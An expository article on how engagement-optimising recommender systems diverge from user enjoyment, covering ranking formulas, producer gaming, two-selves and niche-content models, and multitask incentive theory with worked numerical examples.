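# When recommenders optimise engagement and producers adapt: the gap between the objective and what users enjoy

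## What the recommender optimises, what users enjoy and what producers want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each person who opens a website or an app, such as the videos on a home page, the posts in a feed or the next song. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, using records of what that person and many others have done before. Most large recommenders rank highest the content they predict the user will react to, because reactions leave a record and enjoyment mostly does not. The people who make the content have their own reasons to find out which reactions bring an audience.

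Suppose a video site orders its home page by predicted clicks. A producer with a spare week can use it to improve the video, with better footage and a tighter edit, or to write a title that oversells it. Both can raise clicks, and click counts don't distinguish between them, but viewers benefit from the better video and are worse off with the inflated title.

### How a ranking system is built

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that most commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough algorithm then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A more accurate model scores each candidate for the particular user and moment, and the highest-scoring items become the feed. Many systems finally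 compare the remaining items with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the page.

The score is the heart of it. For each candidate the model estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways, such as clicking, liking or replying, and the recommender adds up those estimates with weights:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that response. On the video site only clicks count, so the score is the predicted probability of a click. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities from the weights. A probability is a forecast that can be checked against later behaviour, whereas a weight is the platform's judgement of what a response is worth, which click data can't determine.

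X, formerly Twitter, is a large-scale example that outsiders can examine because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version, which gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from others, and predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each. That release omitted the actual weights on these predictions, so outsiders could see which responses the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published a set of weights in August 2026. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a predicted reply had a weight of 5, a repost 1, a like 0.5 and a report to the moderators −234.

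In an invented example, a post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a repost scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16. A 0.1% chance of a report would lower that score by 0.234, to −0.074. The weights date quickly. Li and Gao record a reply weight of 13.5 in the 2023 version of the formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing about that release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, warned that platforms often adjust their weights.

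Adding the predictions up also makes them interchangeable. At the August 2026 weights, a ten-point rise in the percentage chance of a like counts as much as a one-point rise in the percentage chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and worry that a post can rise in the ranking on one-click reactions alone, even if it is unlikely to prompt a response that takes thought.

The final stage is retraining. Users' reactions to what the system has shown them become the data for the next version of the model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats this loop as a problem in control engineering. The data are skewed because people can react only to items they have seen, and items near the top of a list attract attention whatever their merit. The loop can make this skew worse. If inflated titles drew clicks on the video site last month,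 the retrained model will predict more clicks for similar titles this month.

### What each party wants

Users, the platform and the producers all have a stake in the ranking. Users want content that is worth their time. The platform wants a return, and engagement is a convenient way to get it. Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that arises in normal use of a product and that its designers think correlates with value to somebody. An engagement signal is a recorded behaviour of this kind, such as a click, a share or a minute of watching, that the recommender predicts and rewards. The signal becomes a proxy objective when the platform optimises it in place of what it stands for.

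A site funded by advertising can make money from engagement by selling ad space. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) sets this out in a formal model that separates users' true preferences from the preferences their behaviour reveals. In the model, an engagement-maximising platform's payoff depends only on the revealed preferences. A subscription service has a somewhat different interest because it needs people to stay, but it also relies on behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures the recommender's value by the extra engagement it generates. The study states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but its model covers only what people choose.

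Producers want exposure, meaning the number of times the site shows their content, regardless of what users get from it. Some want money and others political influence, but Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, argue that these motives often lead to the same practical goal. On YouTube, income rises in proportion to views. Most people who post there earn little, but a few popular, high-earning producers draw most of the traffic, and they have a strong incentive to study the ranking. They cannot see how the recommender represents their videos internally, but they have detailed statistics on who watched and what drove engagement, and they can copy rivals and experiment. When a platform publishes its ranking weights, producers have less to work out for themselves. Business Today, for example, ended its report on X's formula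 with a takeaway for creators.

Producers can raise the engagement signal through quality effort, which also raises enjoyment, or through gaming effort, which lowers enjoyment. Work on the video itself counts as quality effort if it also brings clicks, perhaps because satisfied viewers come back to the channel. The inflated title is gaming effort when it draws people to a video they would have been happier to skip.

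How much of each a producer chooses depends on what rivals do, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no producer would gain by changing only their own. Hron and colleagues study such equilibria in a model where the recommender and the audience stay fixed and each producer chooses content to maximise their share of attention. They prove that there may be no equilibrium in which every producer settles on a single piece of content. An equilibrium always exists if producers may randomise, which can also represent a producer dividing time among several kinds of content. The proofs assume that producers are rational, fully informed and in complete control of how the recommender represents their work. Hron and colleagues consider complete control the least realistic of these assumptions, but defend the three together as a fair first approximation for producers with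 strong financial motives.

### What counts as enjoyment

Enjoyment is the value a user gets from content, minus what the time would otherwise have been worth to them. A mildly amusing video adds something if it replaces an hour of boredom, but may leave the user worse off if it replaces sleep. User welfare is enjoyment averaged over users and over the content they consume.

Platforms seldom record what users enjoy. They log clicks and minutes automatically, but to find out what someone thought of a video they have to ask, and they survey only a tiny fraction of their users (some also train models to predict the answers). Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour is an unreliable substitute. Time spent on a page can vary a good deal depending on whether it was the first result the user clicked, and if older people read more slowly, time spent will overstate their satisfaction. *Functional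 Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural records over-represent fast emotional responses, especially where people move through content quickly, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would endorse on reflection.

There is a further difficulty, which better measurement would not remove. "Value" has at least three plausible meanings here.

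- **Pleasure in the moment** is how the user feels while watching.
- **Judgement on reflection** is what the user says afterwards about whether the video was worth it. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate past recommendations.
- **Choice in advance** is what the user would have picked beforehand, away from the pull of the feed.

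Well-being researchers already use a version of the contrast between feeling and judgement, since their questionnaires cover both people's emotions and their considered assessment of their lives. Studies of self-control provide evidence that choice in advance is a separate matter. In a 2021 experiment cited by Stray and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues found that people used social media less once they could limit their own future screen time. Anwar and Hardt, whose work *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reviews, formalise the distinction between what tempts users and what serves their long-term interests, and show that a recommender can exploit the difference.

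A single viewing session can score differently on all three standards. Suppose someone at dinner would choose to stop watching at eleven that night, but then watches crime clips until one in the morning, gripped throughout. The next day, she calls two of the clips excellent and the rest a waste. A recommender that kept her watching did well on momentary pleasure, had a mixed record on her later reflection, and failed on her earlier choice.

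None of the three meanings is obviously the right one. Momentary pleasure is probably the closest to what watch time measures, but it leaves out regret. Reflective answers change with the wording of the question and with what respondents think sounds respectable. Plans made in advance can be too strict, and most users never make any that a platform could observe. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) finds that existing methods of asking people about their values more broadly are either hard to generalise or incomplete, and that little is known about how users weigh one value against another. Any estimate of how far a recommender falls short therefore needs to specify which meaning it uses, because the same feed can look harmless under one and harmful under another.

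### Two ways to lose welfare

Once the meaning of enjoyment is settled, the mismatch between signal and enjoyment can be written as two separate losses. Let $W(O, C)$ be user welfare when the recommender ranks catalogue $C$ by objective $O$, where the objective is either the engagement signal, $S$, or enjoyment, $E$. For a fixed catalogue, one whose content does not change when the objective changes, the loss is

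$$L_{\text{fixed}}(C) = W(E, C) - W(S, C)$$

This fixed-catalogue loss is the welfare users lose because the site picks from existing videos by clicks instead of by enjoyment. It cannot be negative if the site measures enjoyment accurately and, when picking by enjoyment, always shows the best existing videos.

Producers do respond, however, and they respond differently to different objectives. Let $C_S$ be the catalogue in equilibrium when the site ranks by the signal, and $C_E$ the catalogue in equilibrium when it ranks by enjoyment. The adapted loss compares the two objectives after producers have adjusted to each:

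$$L_{\text{adapted}} = W(E, C_E) - W(S, C_S)$$

Adding and subtracting $W(E, C_S)$ splits the adapted loss into a part that comes from poor selection and a part that comes from different content:

$$L_{\text{adapted}} = \big[\,W(E, C_S) - W(S, C_S)\,\big] + \big[\,W(E, C_E) - W(E, C_S)\,\big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the fixed-catalogue loss on the content produced under click-ranking. The right-hand bracket is the welfare difference due to the change of catalogue. It need not be positive, since producers might respond to enjoyment-ranking in a way that also leaves users worse off. If there are several equilibria, the adapted loss has several values, so an analyst has to specify which equilibrium the figure refers to.

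The two losses can be very different on the video site. Suppose it has two producers and one slot on its home page, and that enjoyment is measured in points above the viewer's best alternative use of the time. In the old catalogue, 12% of people who see one video click on it, and those who watch it get 6 points of enjoyment. The other video gets clicks from 10% and gives its viewers 4 points. The same video is ahead on both clicks and enjoyment, so the fixed-catalogue loss is zero and clicks look like an excellent signal of enjoyment.

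For the next month, each producer can make an improved video (13% click rate and 7 points for enjoyment) or one with an exaggerated title (18% and 2 points), at the same cost. Producers with equal scores share the slot. When the site ranks by clicks, exaggerating wins more exposure whatever the rival does. It wins all of the exposure instead of half if the rival improves, and half instead of none if the rival exaggerates, so both producers exaggerate. When the site ranks by enjoyment, the same reasoning leads both to improve.

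| Catalogue | Welfare, ranked by clicks | Welfare, ranked by enjoyment | Fixed-catalogue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old videos | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After producers adapt to clicks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After producers adapt to enjoyment | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The adapted loss is 7 − 2 = 5 points, yet within every row the choice of objective makes no difference to users. This is an extreme case, with numbers chosen so that the whole loss comes from the change of catalogue. On a real site, one would expect some loss from that change and some from the choice of objective within a given catalogue.

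### Why a test on users misses the producers

Platforms usually evaluate a new ranking with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. Both groups draw on the same catalogue. If the platform surveys enjoyment in each group, the difference between them estimates $L_{\text{fixed}}(C)$ for the catalogue in place during the test. On the video site, this estimate would be zero every time. A test that compares only clicks estimates neither loss.

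Hron and colleagues give two reasons why such tests miss the producers' response. Producers take time to adapt, often longer than a test lasts, and a platform cannot easily assign them to separate treatment groups. A longer test would solve only the first problem. A producer whose audience includes users from both groups makes one video for all of them, tailored to some blend of the two rankings. That video then appears in both groups, so its effect on welfare largely cancels when the platform subtracts one group's results from the other's.

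If producers have already adjusted to clicks, a test on today's catalogue still captures part of the adapted loss. It measures the left-hand bracket, the poor selection from content that clicks have shaped, but misses the improved videos that producers have not yet had a reason to make. Hron and colleagues propose to fill this gap with an audit before deployment, in which the platform computes the equilibrium that a planned algorithm would induce and inspects the resulting content. The audit's reliability depends on how accurately it models producers' behaviour.

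This kind of problem is usually described with Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of school examinations. When scores decide who moves up a year, instructors begin to teach to the test. In this reading, the people being measured change what they do, and the law describes the adapted loss, specifically the part caused by the change of catalogue. In another common reading, nobody reacts. A site that picks the items with the highest signal tends to pick those whose signal overstates how much users will enjoy them. This selection effect is the fixed-catalogue loss, and an inflated title that was already online before the site began ranking by clicks is enough to cause it.

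## Testing the signal against enjoyment when the content is fixed

An engagement signal can mislead a platform even if no producer reacts to it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host takes the empty bowl as evidence that the guest wants more and refills it, and the guest eats more than they would have liked.

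The platform in their model also wants users to enjoy themselves, but it has no data on enjoyment, so it maximises session length instead. Any harm therefore comes from misreading users rather than from pursuing profit.

### A user with two selves

The user scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other is reflective and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, but the model doesn't depend on the psychological theory behind those names. Four numbers describe a session:

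- $v$, the value per item: what the reflective self gets on average from an item while it still wants more.
- $W$, the outside value: what the user could have got elsewhere in the time one item takes. (This is a single number, not the welfare function $W(O, C)$.)
- $q$, the span: the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- $p$, the moreishness: the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

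The impulsive self acts first. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the site, and it takes into account that the impulsive self may later keep the user there.

A session then has two phases. In the wanted phase, each item has a probability $1-q$ of being the last one the reflective self wants, so the phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each of these items brings a net gain of $v-W$. In the unwanted phase, the reflective self gets nothing more from the feed but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees no unwanted items with probability $1-p$, exactly one with probability $p(1-p)$, and so on, which averages out at $p/(1-p)$. Each unwanted item costs $W$, the value of the time. Adding the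 phases gives expected enjoyment $S$ and expected session length $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Both formulas assume that the user visits. If the expression for enjoyment is negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, and let moreishness rise.

| Moreishness $p$ | Expected enjoyment | Expected session length |
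|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 |
| above 2/3 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

With no moreishness ($p = 0$), the user watches two items on average and gains a point from each. At $p = 0.5$, the user also watches one unwanted item and loses a point. At $p = 2/3$, the user watches two unwanted items, which cancel the whole gain. Above that, the user is better off staying away, so session length falls from four items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

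Enjoyment never falls below zero in the model because users predict it correctly. Someone who underestimated the pull of the feed would keep coming back when $p = 0.75$, see three unwanted items per visit and lose a point each time. The model may therefore understate the harm to people who keep returning to a site they regret using. It also leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues note may play a major part in overconsumption.

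Exactly how users lose interest matters less. In an alternative version, the value of each item shrinks by a constant factor as the session goes on, and the reflective self wants to leave after a certain number of items. Higher moreishness makes the reflective self choose an earlier cut-off. Session length then rises with moreishness but drops suddenly each time the cut-off moves. Behaviour is otherwise similar. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler division of control, in which the reflective self decides whether to start a session and the impulsive self decides how long it lasts.

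### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose the platform changes its feed and the average session grows from two items to three. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, span may have risen from 0.5 to 2/3 with no moreishness, which would raise enjoyment from 2 to 3. Or moreishness may have risen from 0 to 0.5 with no change in span, which would lower enjoyment from 2 to 1. An A/B test that compares average session length would give the same result in both cases.

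Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths would not help either. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes neither the formula for length nor the probability of any possible length. A feed with $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$ produces the same distribution of session lengths as one with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, with an average of 3.5 items. Yet enjoyment is 1.5 points in the first feed, which has the longer span, and 0.5 in the second, which is more moreish. More data of this kind would measure the distribution more precisely but would not distinguish the two feeds.

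### Content manifolds

A platform can't set $p$, $q$ and $v$ directly. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic or format, and each selection brings some combination of the three hidden numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that the platform can offer its content manifold. They compare kinds of content to kinds of food. Some salads are harder to stop eating than others, but salads as a group differ from junk food, and a cook who served whatever people ate most of would serve them better from a salad menu than from a junk food menu.

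A platform can move along a manifold by mixing sources. If a feed draws 70% of its items at random from science videos and 30% from sports highlights, its moreishness, span and value are weighted averages of the two sources' figures, in the same proportions. The platform can therefore change all three numbers without anyone making a new video, although producers may also choose how moreish to make their work.

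Whether longer sessions mean more enjoyment depends on how span, value and moreishness change. If the platform can raise span and value together while moreishness stays at zero, session length and enjoyment rise together, and the selection that maximises one also maximises the other.

When only moreishness can change, the selection with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero enjoyment (Proposition 3.1). This is because every increase in $p$ lengthens the session as long as the user keeps visiting, so a platform that maximises length raises $p$ until a visit is barely worth making. In the worked example, this happens at $p = 2/3$. The best selection has $p = 0$ and gives 2 points of enjoyment, so the fixed-catalogue loss is the full 2 points per visit.

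Moreishness may also come with something the reflective self values, since a gripping documentary can be a good one. Proposition 3.2 covers a manifold where value rises with moreishness along a straight line, $v = v_0 + \alpha p$. The selection that is best for the user then has

$$p = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{W(1-q)}{\alpha}}$$

The proof shows that this applies only if $\alpha$ is greater than $W(1-q)$. If value rises more slowly than that, zero moreishness is best. In either case, the selection that maximises session length again leaves the user with zero enjoyment.

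With $v_0 = 2$, $\alpha = 2$ and the other numbers as before, the best level of moreishness is 0.5. The table compares this manifold with the one where value stays at 2.

| Moreishness $p$ | Session length on either manifold | Enjoyment if $v = 2$ | Enjoyment if $v = 2 + 2p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 |

Session length doesn't depend on $v$ while the user keeps visiting, so the platform sees the same figures on both manifolds up to $p = 2/3$. On the manifold where value rises, the platform can push moreishness further, to about 0.84. This user's enjoyment increases as sessions lengthen from two items to three, but is back to zero when they reach 7.4 items at that upper limit.

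### When maximising engagement fails

Theorem 4.1 limits how the two goals can conflict. Suppose one selection maximises session length, another maximises enjoyment, and neither maximises both. Then the selection with the longer sessions must either be more moreish than the other or have both a longer span and a lower value per item.

The proof works by elimination. If the selection with the longest sessions is not more moreish, its sessions must be longer because its span is longer. A longer span with no extra moreishness would also raise enjoyment unless each item were worth less, so value per item must be lower.

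A longer span combined with lower value can hurt even a user who has perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With $p = 0$ and $W = 1$, a feed with $q = 0.5$ and $v = 2$ gives two points of enjoyment over two items, while a padded feed with $q = 0.8$ and $v = 1.2$ gives one point over five items. The viewer of the padded feed still wants each next video because the problem is not solved yet. Session length would therefore be an unsafe objective even if nobody watched impulsively.

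Theorem 4.2 describes a case in which the objective works reasonably well. If moreishness never exceeds a small number $a$, and the value of every available selection lies within $b$ of some level $v_0$, then choosing the longest sessions costs the user at most

$$2b\,\mathbb{E}[T^*] + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[T^*]$ is the session length under the selection that is best for the user. With $a = b = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$, $W = 1$ and a best session of three items, the loss is at most 0.41 points out of about 3. The bound grows with session length because a small shortfall in value repeats with every item. The theorem is useful to a platform only if it has some independent reason to believe that its content is all of similar value and not very moreish, since session lengths cannot establish either.

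The same difficulty affects the design of the page. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next video from several thumbnails. More thumbnails give the reflective self a better choice, but they also raise the chance that one of them tempts the impulsive self. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce too many options, though it can also produce too few. In one example, a user who wants a single video always watches something when the page offers one option. When it offers two, the user holds out for a good video and sometimes leaves without watching anything. Enjoyment is higher with two options but consumption is lower, so a test on engagement would favour the page with one.

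### What further data would help

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data for finding out what sort of manifold a platform is on, including surveys after a session. Because survey answers are scarce, they propose using the surveys to check when engagement can be trusted, not as the sole measure of every change. If the changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length.

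A platform can also learn from how satisfaction varies with session length. When moreishness exceeds span, very long sessions are mostly unwanted time, so enjoyment eventually falls as sessions get longer; it eventually rises if span is greater. With $v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, the paper's formula gives average enjoyment of 2 points for sessions of one item, 2.9 for six, 2.2 for ten and −3.6 for twenty. A platform that saw satisfaction rise and then fall could infer that its content was valuable but also very moreish. This assumes that the survey answers track the reflective self's enjoyment, perhaps with some noise.

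A more direct approach is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the model the difference is $p/(1-p)$ items, so $p$ can be calculated from it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this regretted time the target. Regretted time is zero for someone who never visits, and on the manifold where value rises with moreishness, the best selection still includes one unwanted item per session.

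Platforms already record the number of visitors. Suppose half of a site's members have an outside value of 1 and the other half 1.5, with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.5$. At $p = 0$ everyone visits and watches two items. At $p = 0.5$ the members with an outside value of 1.5 stay away and the rest watch three. Average session length among visitors rises from 2 to 3, which a platform tracking only that average would count as an improvement, but consumption per member falls from 2 to 1.5.

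Design changes can also serve as experiments. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to reflect and decide to leave. If many leave as soon as they see one, they had probably been staying longer than they wanted to. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences require an assumption about how the feature affects users, which the behavioural data can't supply.

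*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), by the same researchers and Jens Ludwig, points out that some recorded actions are more automatic than others. A click takes little thought, while finishing an article or writing a comment usually takes more. When clicks and these more deliberate actions point to different conclusions about an item, the platform has reason to doubt that the clicks reflect what users want. Putting more weight on the deliberate actions would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even those are partly automatic. Estimating the remaining bias takes a psychological model.

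### A failure that needs no impulsive self

Engagement can also mislead because it counts choices without measuring how much each one mattered. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, using a model where users always pick what is best for them.

In each round the recommender shows two items, and the user takes one of them or an outside option. There are two types of content. Popular items have the same average value, $V$, for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share $f$ of users and are worse than the outside option for everyone else:

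$$\text{niche value} = \begin{cases} (1-f)/f & \text{for a share } f \text{ of users} \\ -1 & \text{for the rest} \end{cases}$$

If $f$ is 1%, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99 points and the other users value them at −1. The average value of niche items is then zero, the same as the outside option. Every option's value also includes a random term, redrawn each round, so users don't always choose the same type. The platform knows $V$ and $f$ but has to learn which users like niche content from their choices. It discounts each future round by a factor $\delta$, which is close to 1 for a patient platform.

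Engagement is the discounted number of rounds in which the user takes a recommended item. With $V = 1$, a user who sees two popular items takes one of them 84% of the time. Replacing one of the two with a niche item raises this to nearly 100% for a niche enthusiast, a gain of at most 16 percentage points whether the item is worth 9 points to them or 99. For everyone else, the replacement lowers the rate to about 76%. Since the platform doesn't know in advance who the enthusiasts are, it has to lower the rate for many users to find a few enthusiasts. By Theorem 1, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche content if $f$ is small enough.

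Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative policy, PEAR, which begins by showing every user one popular and one niche item. After each choice, it updates its estimate of the probability that the user is an enthusiast. It keeps showing the mixed pair while that probability is at least as high as at the start, and otherwise switches to two popular items.

The trial is short for most people. When $f$ is very small, the enthusiasts value niche items so highly that they almost always take them, so a single refusal is nearly conclusive. Other users take the niche item only 9% of the time, and on average they see about 1.1 mixed pairs before the switch. With $V = 1$ and $f$ close to zero, the results compared with the policy that maximises engagement are:

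| Discount factor $\delta$ | Change in engagement | Change in enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that values only the current round bears the full loss from the trial, but a patient one spreads that brief loss over many rounds, and the enthusiasts benefit in every round. As $\delta$ approaches 1, PEAR comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible engagement, and close to the enjoyment that a recommender could provide if it knew every user's taste from the start. The policy never measures enjoyment, and it loses little by exploring because one of the two slots still holds a popular item.

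The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. For a patient platform, it is $1/\ln(1+2e^{V})$ of the enjoyment that popular content alone provides. This share falls from 54% at $V = 1$ to 27% at $V = 3$ as popular content gets better. The results also describe the limit in which $f$ shrinks to zero and the few remaining enthusiasts gain enormously. The gain averages about one point per user per round, but almost all of it goes to this tiny minority, while most users just have a slightly worse first round or two.

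Besbes and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in numerical tests, where the platform knows neither $V$ nor the distribution of niche values. In a simple policy, the platform shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to whichever type the user chose more often. When few users liked niche content and the platform was patient, this policy again gave up very little engagement for a large gain in enjoyment. The model still has only two types of content, and its users never tire of either, so the percentages are not estimates for a real platform.

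### Which self counts

The two-selves model, unlike the popular-and-niche model, raises the question of whether the reflective self's judgement should define enjoyment. In that model's formula for enjoyment, an unwanted item subtracts $W$ and adds nothing, even though it appealed to the impulsive self. Someone who thinks that enjoyment is pleasure in the moment would object that the user was having a good time while watching. The reflective self may be a poor judge of that pleasure, and it is not obvious why its judgement should overrule the impulsive self's.

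The objection can reverse the result. Suppose each unwanted item gives momentary pleasure worth $h$. Each one then lowers enjoyment by $W - h$. In the first worked example, with $h = 0.5$, enjoyment at $p = 0.5$ is 1.5 instead of 1. If $h$ is greater than $W$, extra moreishness makes the user better off for as long as they keep visiting.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. They treat those of the reflective self as the actual ones without arguing for that choice. *The Inversion Problem* comes closer to addressing the issue. It defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". It also grants that automatic behaviour is usually very valuable and can work better than deliberation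 in familiar situations.

In the paper's main example, someone who can't resist Doritos keeps a few small bags at home as a compromise between their selves, so that the self that loves Doritos gets part of what it wants. A "smart" pantry that learns from what its owner eats then replaces the small bags with ever larger ones. On this reading, the complaint against the pantry is that it breaks a compromise that took both selves into account. The complaint doesn't require the reflective self to win every time.

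Other papers give reasons for trusting reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. On this definition, reflection can be trusted because it corrects specific defects in the original choice. This standard is more demanding than that of the two-selves model, whose reflective self has foresight but no say in what the platform offers. *Recommended Selves* (2026) appeals to second-order desires (desires about what to desire) and objects to recommenders because behavioural signals correlate poorly with those desires.

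There is also a case against treating behaviour as the neutral alternative. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) gives the example of retirement saving. People save more when deductions come automatically out of future raises than when they reduce present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second would infer the opposite. Behaviour depends partly on how the choice is set up, and on a video site the platform sets it up.

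*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn people's preferences about their own preferences, including which changes in taste they consent to. This would respect both the person who wants to be drawn into a new kind of music and the one who wants to stop watching at eleven. However, users reflect when they are asked about such preferences, so the method gives priority to what they want on reflection. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* adds that exposure to recommendations may itself reshape people's values, in which case even a considered answer is not fully independent of the recommender being tested.

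The disagreement doesn't affect every result. Padded content and neglected niche tastes lower enjoyment without any conflict between selves. Even where there is a conflict, some users act on their reflective preferences by limiting their screen time or deleting an account, which is better evidence that they watch too much than an outsider's opinion is. The hard case is the viewer who stays longer than planned, enjoys it and has no regrets. The two-selves formula gives a loss for that viewer, and a platform that accepts the figure is adopting one side's view of what enjoyment is.

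## Finding which kinds of effort the signal pays producers for

Once producers respond to an engagement signal, its effect on users depends on which kinds of effort it rewards. Employers faced the same problem before recommenders existed. When a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, teaching to the test can crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled such cases, in which an agent has several tasks but the reward is based on measures of only some of them.

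### Rewarding some tasks and not others

The agent divides effort among tasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$ at a personal cost $C(t)$. The principal, such as an employer, benefits from the effort but can't observe it. The principal sees noisy measures of some tasks and pays a wage that rises in a straight line with those measures. If $\alpha_i$ is the pay for a unit of task $i$, the agent works on that task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

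$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

Paying producers for a measured task can change how much effort they put into an unmeasured one, depending on how the two tasks interact. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, as when both use the same hours. Paying for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The case for paying is stronger when the tasks are complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier.

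Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully it is done, and a careless job is worth nothing. The contractor likes working up to a point, and so will do some work without a bonus. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk (Proposition 1). With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to divide their working hours however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on finishing on time always earns more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care.

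Platforms reward producers with exposure rather than a wage, so the closest thing to a fixed fee is a ranking that ignores quality and engagement. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers one such algorithm, which shows viewers their preferred category of content regardless of quality. Creators in that model have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. The outcomes of the two models differ because the contractor does some work for its own sake. Removing the reward might therefore suit a site of hobbyists better than one that relies on commercial producers.

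### A test that weights each effort by its cost

A platform that keeps the reward needs to know what it buys. The following test is a simple illustration in the spirit of the multitask model. Let one unit of effort $k$ raise the signal by $m_k$ and enjoyment by $v_k$, and let $e_k$ units cost the producer $c_k e_k^2/2$, so that each further unit costs more than the last. If the producer earns $r$ per point of signal, the producer chooses efforts to maximise

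$$r\sum_k m_k e_k - \sum_k \frac{c_k e_k^2}{2}$$

The best choice sets $r m_k = c_k e_k$ for each effort, which gives $e_k = r\,m_k/c_k$. Enjoyment then changes by

$$\sum_k v_k e_k = r\sum_k \frac{v_k m_k}{c_k}$$

The reward helps users if the sum on the right is positive and harms them if it is negative. A larger $r$ magnifies the effect without changing its sign.

Suppose the producer can improve a video's quality ($m = 1$, $v = 1$, $c = 4$) or exaggerate its title ($m = 1$, $v = -0.5$, $c = 1$). Quality contributes $1 \times 1/4 = 0.25$ to the sum and exaggeration contributes $-0.5 \times 1/1 = -0.5$, for a total of −0.25. A unit of quality helps twice as much as a unit of exaggeration hurts, but the producer does four times as much exaggeration because it is easier.

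If the platform can recognise clicks that come from exaggeration and counts them at 0.4 of their former weight, the contribution from titles shrinks to −0.2 and the total becomes +0.05. The total would be zero at a weight of 0.5.

In the economics of pay, *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) finds that the best performance measure reflects how much each task benefits the employer, but gives extra weight to tasks the agent finds easy. This applies to beneficial tasks, but when the easy task is harmful, as with exaggerating titles, its ease is a reason to give it less weight.

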